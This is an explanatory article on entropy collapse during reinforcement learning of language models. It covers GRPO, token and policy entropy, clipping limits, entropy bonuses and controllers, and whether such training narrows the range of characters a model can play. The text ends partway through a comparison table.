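# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning and the range of characters a language model can play

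## What are policy entropy and a model's range of characters?

Entropy collapse is a large fall in the randomness of a language model's output during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), until drawing more samples yields little that is new. This worries engineers because the training compares different attempts at the same problem, and a model that makes the same attempt every time leaves nothing to compare. Entropy collapse may also affect the range of characters a model can play. After its first training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of a physicist, a forum user or the villain of a novel. A chatbot presents one voice, and it is an open question whether heavy reinforcement learning only makes that voice more likely or removes the model's ability to produce the others.

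### Predicting text and imitating speakers

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token in a sequence, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Its input is the sequence so far, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next, written as the conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$. This training, called pretraining, adjusts the network until its predictions fit a large body of text, most of it from the internet. For the sentence "The answer is a question", the network has to predict "answer" given "The", then "is" given "The answer", and so on. A model with no other training is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

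A good guess about the next word often depends on who wrote the text, even though speakers are not an explicit part of this procedure. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author: A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long. Of the new articles sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy, although the training data contained no author labels.

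Larger models show the same sensitivity on real text, which is far messier than lists of propositions. In another of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt continues "Pat, who is a physicist, predicts", the model writes that the two will fall at the same rate. If it continues "Pat, who has never seen this demonstration before, predicts", the model writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and adds that Pat is wrong. That model was a version of GPT-3 that already had some training in following instructions, but a pure base model can do the same. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. David writes a lukewarm one. A plausible continuation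 of that story has to reflect what each character wants and knows.

The vocabulary for this picture comes largely from *Simulators* (janus, 2022), which compares the base model to a law of physics and its characters to things that move under that law. The essay calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra, which can have goals that the simulator lacks.

A base model need not settle on one character before it starts writing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot with no hidden notes only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues hold that characters work the same way, with each line of context ruling out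 some speakers and leaving a distribution over the rest. The term "character distribution" here means the range of characters a model can produce, with the probability of each in a given context.

### From base model to assistant

Base models are awkward to use as products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then runs on like a scraped web page through an Arizona senator, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. All the training that makes this difference is called post-training.

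Its usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but on chosen examples of a request followed by a good response, and it is trained only on the tokens of the response. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. The examples label each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and the Assistant is the character who speaks in the assistant's turns.

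In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer, and a second network called the reward model learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, usually on a fixed set of pairs, without sampling new responses.

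Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check instead of on preferences. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. Lambert dates the name to the Tülu 3 project in the autumn of 2024, and writes that training may pass over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown a good deal since then.

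Developers combine these stages in different orders. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open example. Its Think models go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while its RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR, so researchers can study reinforcement learning without the effects of SFT and DPO. In some 2026 recipes, developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then distil them all into one. Marks and colleagues describe a view they call the persona selection model, in which post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pretraining.

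### One step of group-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Much of the research on entropy collapse uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant. A single step works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; take eight here.
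2. A checker or reward model scores each answer. Suppose two of the eight are correct and get 1, and the other six get 0.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

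4. The program updates the network to make the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further from its old value once the change passes a set limit.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the idle remarks in a correct solution get as much credit as its decisive line. Each answer's score is compared only with its group's mean. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A solution that is never sampled gets no reward, however good it would have been.

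### Token entropy and policy entropy

Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are at one position. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, then

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token is certain, and largest when all are equally likely. Suppose a model is about to begin a solution and only four opening words have any chance.

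| Next token | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| "Let" | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| "We" | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| "Suppose" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Entropy (natural log)** | **1.28** | **0.41** |

The exponential of the entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible options, falls from 3.6 to 1.5. The order of the four words doesn't change, so this kind of sharpening is visible only when tokens are sampled. A program that always picks the most likely token would write "First" in both cases.

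Policy entropy is token entropy averaged over all positions in the model's own responses to a set of prompts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, tracked it while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematical model, with GRPO. It started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and was soon close to zero. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in training code, even the starting value is low, equal to the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. Training changes the average both by changing how certain the model is at a given point in a text and by changing which texts it writes.

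Researchers call a fall like this entropy collapse. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, argue that it makes the model explore fewer solutions and also stalls training, because as the answers in a group grow alike, their advantages no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Low entropy does not always mean poor performance, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods, one of which drove entropy close to zero early on and still produced models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Keeping more entropy did not reliably raise accuracy either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately minimising entropy improved results. Policy entropy is therefore best interpreted alongside other evidence.

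### Temperature, the KL penalty and pass@k

Sampling temperature changes how a program draws from the model without changing the model itself. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At a temperature of 2, the trained model in the table would choose among its four words with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07, and the entropy would rise to about 1.02. This recovers most of the lost randomness, but not the old distribution. Options that training has nearly removed would also remain rare. A token with a probability of one in a million, for example, would still have a probability below one in a thousand. Comparing the entropy or variety of two models therefore means little unless both are sampled at the same temperature.

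The KL penalty acts during training. It is a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. At one position the distance is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_v \pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{ref}(v)}$$

which comes to about 0.55 for the change in the table. The training objective subtracts this distance times a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Many makers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. Lambert's explanation is that their runs grew longer and that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores, so developers preferred to let the policy roam. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think has no KL penalty at all, which removes one direct pull back towards the starting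 distribution.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose that, on a test of two questions, one model solves each question half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight samples the first model reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%. Researchers therefore use pass@k with larger $k$ to measure variety, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) does. It captures only the variety that helps to solve problems, so ten different routes to the same correct answer count no more than one.

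### Two kinds of narrowing

A model can lose variety within a context or across contexts. Within a context, its uncertainty for a fixed prompt shrinks, so it gives the same answer whenever it is asked the same question, perhaps word for word. Across contexts, the model can play fewer characters, however the prompt varies, so requests for a novice, a cynic and a medieval monk all produce much the same speaker.

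Andreas's toy encyclopedia shows how independently policy entropy and a model's range of characters can vary. As an article proceeds, its author's type becomes clear, and the range of likely authors for that article narrows almost to one. The network still keeps its full range, because it may begin the next article as another type. But when Andreas forced the network to start from the average internal state of A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type 89% of the time, as an O-type otherwise, and never as a B-type. Even then, the next proposition could be any of many, because an A-type article is a random draw from the A-type's beliefs.

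The same contrast can arise when language models answer the two prompts about Pat. One model might answer the first as a physicist and the second as a newcomer, each with near certainty. Its token entropy would be close to zero, but it could still play both characters. Another model might give the physicist's answer to both prompts in a dozen different wordings, so its entropy would be higher even though it played only one character. To tell these models apart, researchers need to measure both meaning and character, using prompts that call for different speakers. Xu and colleagues, like most who study entropy collapse, trained on mathematics problems, which almost always call for only one character, a solver.

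## Why does entropy fall during reinforcement learning?

On problems like these, a base model's most likely tokens are also, on average, the better choices. Reinforcement learning rewards them, which makes them even more likely and leaves less probability for other tokens. This accounts for most of entropy collapse. Details of the algorithm, such as the clipping rule, can also speed up the fall in entropy or reverse it.

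### How one update changes entropy

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Raising one logit makes that token more probable and shrinks all the other probabilities in the same proportion. The effect on entropy depends on how probable the token already was:

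$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\,\bigl(\log \pi(v) + H\bigr)$$

This is negative when $\pi(v)$ is greater than $e^{-H}$ and positive when it is smaller. Since $e^{H}$ is roughly the number of plausible options, $e^{-H}$ is roughly an equal share of the probability among them. Raising the probability of a token that already has more than this share makes the distribution more lopsided and lowers entropy, while raising that of a token with less evens the distribution out and raises entropy.

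If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) and the dividing line is about 0.45.

| Change | New probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Add 0.5 to the first logit | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Add 0.5 to the third logit | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 |

An update normally changes many logits at once. For small changes, adding up their effects gives

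$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\bigl(\log \pi(v),\ \Delta z_v\bigr)$$

In words, entropy changes by roughly minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit. The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapted this result from earlier work by Jiacai Liu. They combined it with the rule for a basic policy-gradient update, $\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(v)$ is the advantage of choosing token $v$:

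$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\bigl(\log \pi(v),\ \pi(v)A(v)\bigr)$$

The extra factor $\pi(v)$ appears because the model samples likely tokens more often, so they contribute more to the average update. Suppose only the first token in the example leads to a correct answer. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its advantage is 0.3 (a reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.7), and the other two tokens each have an advantage of −0.7. Entropy then falls by about 0.099$\eta$. If only the third token is correct, entropy rises by just 0.032$\eta$. Rewarding a rare token widens the distribution slowly, and only until that token becomes likely. Further reward then narrows it again.

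Hao and colleagues sort the possibilities into four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a rewarded answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a penalised answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four occur in every batch, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on their balance. In their GRPO runs, Xu and colleagues summed the estimated entropy changes over all tokens in each update. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps and approached zero as entropy levelled off.

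On balance, entropy falls because the model's confidence is a fairly good guide to correctness. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was higher on problems the model often solved and lower on hard ones, where its most likely answers were less reliably correct.

### How accurate the covariance formula is

The derivation treats every logit as a separate parameter. In a real network, the logits at different positions depend on the same weights, so an update for one text also changes predictions for others. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this, based on measurements of how uncertain a model was about the words of its prompts instead of its own answers. Training on maths reduced this uncertainty on competition problems and, by a smaller amount, on prompts from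 IF-Eval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

Cui and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the loss of entropy followed similar curves, both large at the start and small later.

The covariance formula explains why entropy tends to fall, but later tests found that it is a poor predictor of how far entropy will fall in a single step. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance in five kinds of run and found only weak correlations with the actual change in entropy. They suspect that the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Hao and colleagues compared the covariance estimate with the true change on three models and found rank correlations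 between 0.04 and 0.08. They blame the assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. Their own estimate, which works token by token and accounts for clipping, reached correlations between 0.61 and 0.72.

### Is entropy the price of accuracy?

Cui and colleagues made the largest set of measurements. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on maths and coding problems, without a KL penalty or any other method of keeping entropy up. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start, then kept declining towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so very little changed in the last two thirds of training.

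Plotting accuracy $R$ against entropy $H$, they found that a simple curve fitted the runs closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. If the relationship holds until entropy reaches zero, accuracy can't exceed $b - a$. With invented constants of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A run that had already reached an entropy of 0.1 could gain only two more percentage points.

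Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve, which suggests that the curve's constants depend on the model and its training data.

But a good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gains. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then flatten out, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues note that researchers using other models or other kinds of training data have seen different patterns. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to a limit built into reinforcement learning.

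Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus, a reward for uncertainty that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of about 0.37. Entropy dipped sharply, recovered and then fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition often used as a benchmark, kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus. Accuracy can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Over five maths benchmarks, however, the run with the bonus scored only slightly higher on average, at 45.4% compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO.

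Models don't always lose entropy as they become more accurate. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and entropy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but correlations within 0.15 of zero on four of the five maths benchmarks. On IF-Eval, the correlation was +0.63 for the Qwen model and −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Other experiments also suggest that the ceiling applies only to runs in which entropy has collapsed. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps. Its test score stopped improving at about the same point, while a run with stable entropy kept improving. In *PAEC* (2026), entropy fell rapidly at first under all four methods. It then kept falling under plain GRPO but settled at a moderate level under the paper's own method, which did not harm the model's pass@16.

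Cui and colleagues' remedies kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the baseline at its plateau, and improved average accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one. But they found no clear relationship between how much entropy they preserved and how well the model did. Their curve is best understood as describing training without any intervention to preserve entropy.

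### What makes the collapse faster or slower

Jin and colleagues also varied one part of the training at a time. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. The table gives each run's final entropy and the average accuracy of its best checkpoint on five maths benchmarks.

| Run | Updates per batch | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.37 | 20.4% |
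| GRPO | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper clipping limit of 1.28 instead of 1.20 | 4 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower clipping limit of 0.72 instead of 0.80 | 4 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower clipping limit of 0.88 instead of 0.80 | 4 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 4 | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 4 | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 4 | 0.884 | 42.7% |
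| 616 similar problems | 1 | 0.024 | 45.1% |
| 616 random problems | 1 | 0.029 | 41.2% |

Final entropy differed by a factor of 60 between runs, while accuracy stayed between 41% and 45%.

Clipping limits apply to the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, so an upper limit of 1.20 corresponds to a rise of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens in good answers, which are the ones that would raise entropy. The lower limit helps to preserve entropy by keeping training from suppressing rare tokens in bad answers too far. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

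*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reports that the upper limit affects entropy more than the lower limit at standard settings, so entropy falls even when the rewards are completely random. The covariance formula can't explain this fall, because random rewards have no relation to probability and the formula therefore implies that entropy should stay constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the formula as unsuitable for analysing such training.

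Even so, clipping isn't the main cause of collapse. With one update per batch, the new and old probabilities are identical when the program calculates the update, so clipping never takes effect. The single-update run in the table still lost about two thirds of its entropy, and the run without clipping lost more than four fifths.

**Off-policy updates.** To save time, developers often split a batch of answers into parts and update the model once for each part. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly older version of the model, so the later updates are called off-policy. Jin and colleagues found that extra updates amplify the existing trend in entropy, speeding up its fall at the standard limits and its rise when the upper limit was 1.28. Xu and colleagues, however, saw almost the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight. Their single-update training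 used a learning rate nearly three times as high, which may have made up for having fewer updates.

**Training data.** Entropy tended to end lower when models trained on fewer problems. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Jin and colleagues compared random selections of problems with equally large sets of similar ones. Entropy was lower with the similar problems at four of the five sizes, but the differences were small. Training on one set of 616 similar problems still produced slightly higher accuracy than training on the full 17,000.

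Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages caused the most severe entropy collapse in the table, while training only on tokens with negative or zero advantages more than doubled entropy. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on only correct or only wrong answers. Most tokens in a sampled answer already had high probability, so rewarding the answer mainly makes likely tokens more likely, while penalising it mainly shifts probability from them to alternatives. Ordinary GRPO does both at once, and the rewarded answers usually have the greater effect.

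Collapse also makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. When Jin and colleagues penalised entropy to worsen the collapse, the model became even more overconfident and the gap narrowed further. Rewarding entropy had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became less calibrated after GRPO. The narrower gap may be one reason the covariance shrinks during training, since probability and advantage are less closely linked when a model is almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones.

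### Entropy is concentrated at branching points

Policy entropy is an average over tokens whose individual entropies vary widely. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote while working on AIME problems. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The top fifth therefore contributed at least 0.13 to the average, and the bottom half only about 0.005.

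The most uncertain tokens were often words that begin a new step or change direction, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The most certain ones tended to complete a word, a piece of code or part of a formula already under way. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain positions forking tokens, because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found higher entropy at connecting words such as "first" and "because".

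One experiment tested whether the forks matter by sampling the most uncertain fifth of tokens (the forks) at one temperature and all other tokens at another. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, which sometimes produced nonsense.

The forks also provide most of the useful training signal. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using an upper clipping limit of 1.28. They compared training on all tokens with training on only the fifth where the model was most uncertain. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training on only the uncertain tokens raised accuracy from 55.8% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME 2025. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it barely changed average accuracy over six benchmarks, from 53.7%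 to 54.2%. Training on only the other four fifths of tokens made accuracy much worse.

Reinforcement learning mostly did not change which positions were most uncertain. After 1,360 steps of DAPO on the 14-billion-parameter model, more than 86% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same as for the base model. Entropy in this run increased most at positions where it was already high, which fits the effect of a higher upper clipping limit.

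Cui and colleagues report that the updates driving collapse are also concentrated in a few tokens. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average token contributed 0.003 to the covariance, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. They could change the whole course of entropy during training by restricting the updates for roughly one token in every 1,000 to 10,000.

Some of the early fall in average entropy, however, may reflect more predictable wording, with little effect on how the model approaches a problem. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) examined the early, fast-improving stage of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. Entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important for reasoning became more frequent.

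## How can training stop entropy from collapsing?

Small changes to the training step can prevent the collapse because so few tokens drive it. Controlling entropy afterwards is harder, and several methods raise it enough to do harm.

### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy adds entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J = \text{expected reward} + \beta H$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. It is hard to set because the best distribution can be very sensitive to it. Suppose a model must pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,001, where one token earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The best distribution under this objective gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. At $\beta = 0.05$ the correct token gets 99.98% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gets 18%, and the 100,000 wrong tokens share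 the rest. In real training, one reward covers thousands of tokens. The pressure towards certainty also changes as the model improves, so a coefficient that works early may fail later.

When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a fixed entropy bonus coefficient of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and responses became much longer. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also report that entropy explodes with a direct bonus, while it collapses under plain GRPO. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that computing the bonus exactly also uses a lot of memory, because the program has to hold scores for the whole vocabulary at every position.

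### Raising only the upper clipping limit

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addressed entropy collapse by changing the clipping rule instead of adding an entropy bonus. The change, known as clip-higher, raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.20 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.80.

The usual upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens in good answers. If every batch rewards such a token and raises its probability as much as the limit allows, the probability takes 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50%, compared with 16 under a limit of 1.28. In the *DAPO* experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

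With equal upper and lower clipping limits, the entropy of Qwen2.5-32B fell quickly, and the answers within some groups became nearly identical. Clip-higher kept entropy up. On AIME 2024, plain GRPO scored 30%. A fix for over-long answers raised the score to 36%, adding clip-higher raised it to 38%, and three further changes brought the full method to 50%. Clip-higher contributed two of the 20 points, although its share might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

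Its effect also depends on the precision of the software's arithmetic. Many training programs round log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding makes the calculated ratios too high on average. Tokens in good answers then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens in bad answers reach the lower limit too late, which partly counteracts clip-higher. When they trained Qwen3-8B with *DAPO* on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents complete tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps, entropy collapsed. After they removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. The rounding had changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Some published cases of collapse may therefore be numerical artefacts, though this can't explain collapse in runs with one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect.

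### Restraining the tokens with the highest covariance

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Both methods subtract the batch averages from each token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two results. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of the tokens with high products out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with high products in the update but adds a penalty for changing their probabilities. In the settings listed by *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), the penalty applies to the top 0.02% of tokens.

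Clip-Cov and KL-Cov mainly protect rare tokens in wrong answers, which ordinary training would make even rarer. These tokens have the largest products of log-probability and advantage, each measured relative to its average. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token that the model was certain of, in a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73, has a product of 0.52. A token with a probability of 0.1%, in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, has a product of about 3.8.

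In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) published logs from trying most of these remedies, one after another, on a Qwen3-4B agent trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

| Version | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 and 3 | Bonus, with two different coefficients | Rose until the output was incoherent, more slowly with the smaller bonus |
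| 4 | Clip-higher | Collapsed, but later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov and clip-higher | Swung up and down, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 |

In version 1, the agent's answers to each question became too similar for it to learn from them, though nothing crashed and the reward showed little sign of trouble. Version 5 is weaker evidence for Clip-Cov than it appears in the table, because it also used a reward that gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. Version 5's best result, 66.7% on the question set TriviaQA, came from a test of about 36 questions. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

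Clip-Cov can also fail completely. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer in a group was wrong, the advantages were zero, so training had almost no signal for repairing the model.

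### Holding entropy at a target

A fixed setting can't respond when entropy drifts, so some methods measure entropy at each step and adjust the setting. The simplest turns the bonus on when entropy is below a target and off when it is above. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting value this way in an experiment. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found this more flexible than other remedies, but warned that the target needs careful calibration.

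Petrenko and colleagues proposed two controllers that use the model's initial entropy as the target. ADAPO adjusts the upper clipping limit. It starts at 1.28, and the permitted rise of 28% grows or shrinks by a twentieth at each step, within a range of 20% to 32%. REPO-R changes the advantages instead. For a token with probability $p$, the new advantage is

$$A' = A\,(1 - \zeta \log p) \ \text{ if } A > 0, \qquad A' = A\,(1 + \zeta \log p) \ \text{ if } A < 0$$

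When $\zeta = 0.05$, a token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more credit in a good answer and 23% less blame in a bad one. A token at 90% is almost unaffected. The program doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high. If halving isn't enough, $\zeta$ becomes negative and pushes entropy down.

### Balancing and scheduling entropy

On-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO), the method of Xu and colleagues, needs no target. It estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, then adds up the increases, $P$, and the decreases, $N$. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

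$$\lambda = \frac{N - P}{N + P}$$

If the increases total 4 and the decreases 6, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8. Entropy should then stay constant, to the extent that the estimate is accurate. In training, entropy followed a smooth, stable path. $\lambda$ averaged only about 0.001, so the two totals were usually very close. But recalculating $\lambda$ for every batch gave an average accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 49.8% when it was fixed at its average value.

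Other researchers want entropy to change during training. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, gave rare tokens looser clipping limits than common ones and varied the limits over time. Their most successful schedule increases entropy in the first half of training by letting the probabilities of rare tokens in good answers rise further than usual, then reduces it in the second half by letting the probabilities of rare tokens in bad answers fall further.

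The model's reward started lower than under GRPO but ended higher. With this schedule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.1% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for GRPO and 53.6% for clip-higher. The gain for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was much smaller, from 46.7% to 47.4%. In Chen and colleagues' approach, the model explores while entropy is high, and the schedule then lowers entropy to improve accuracy. The accuracy gains are therefore little evidence that the finished model is more varied than one trained with GRPO.

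### More entropy is not always better

Xu and colleagues compared most of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and pass@32 on AIME 2024.

| Method | Updates per batch | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.5% | 59.8% |
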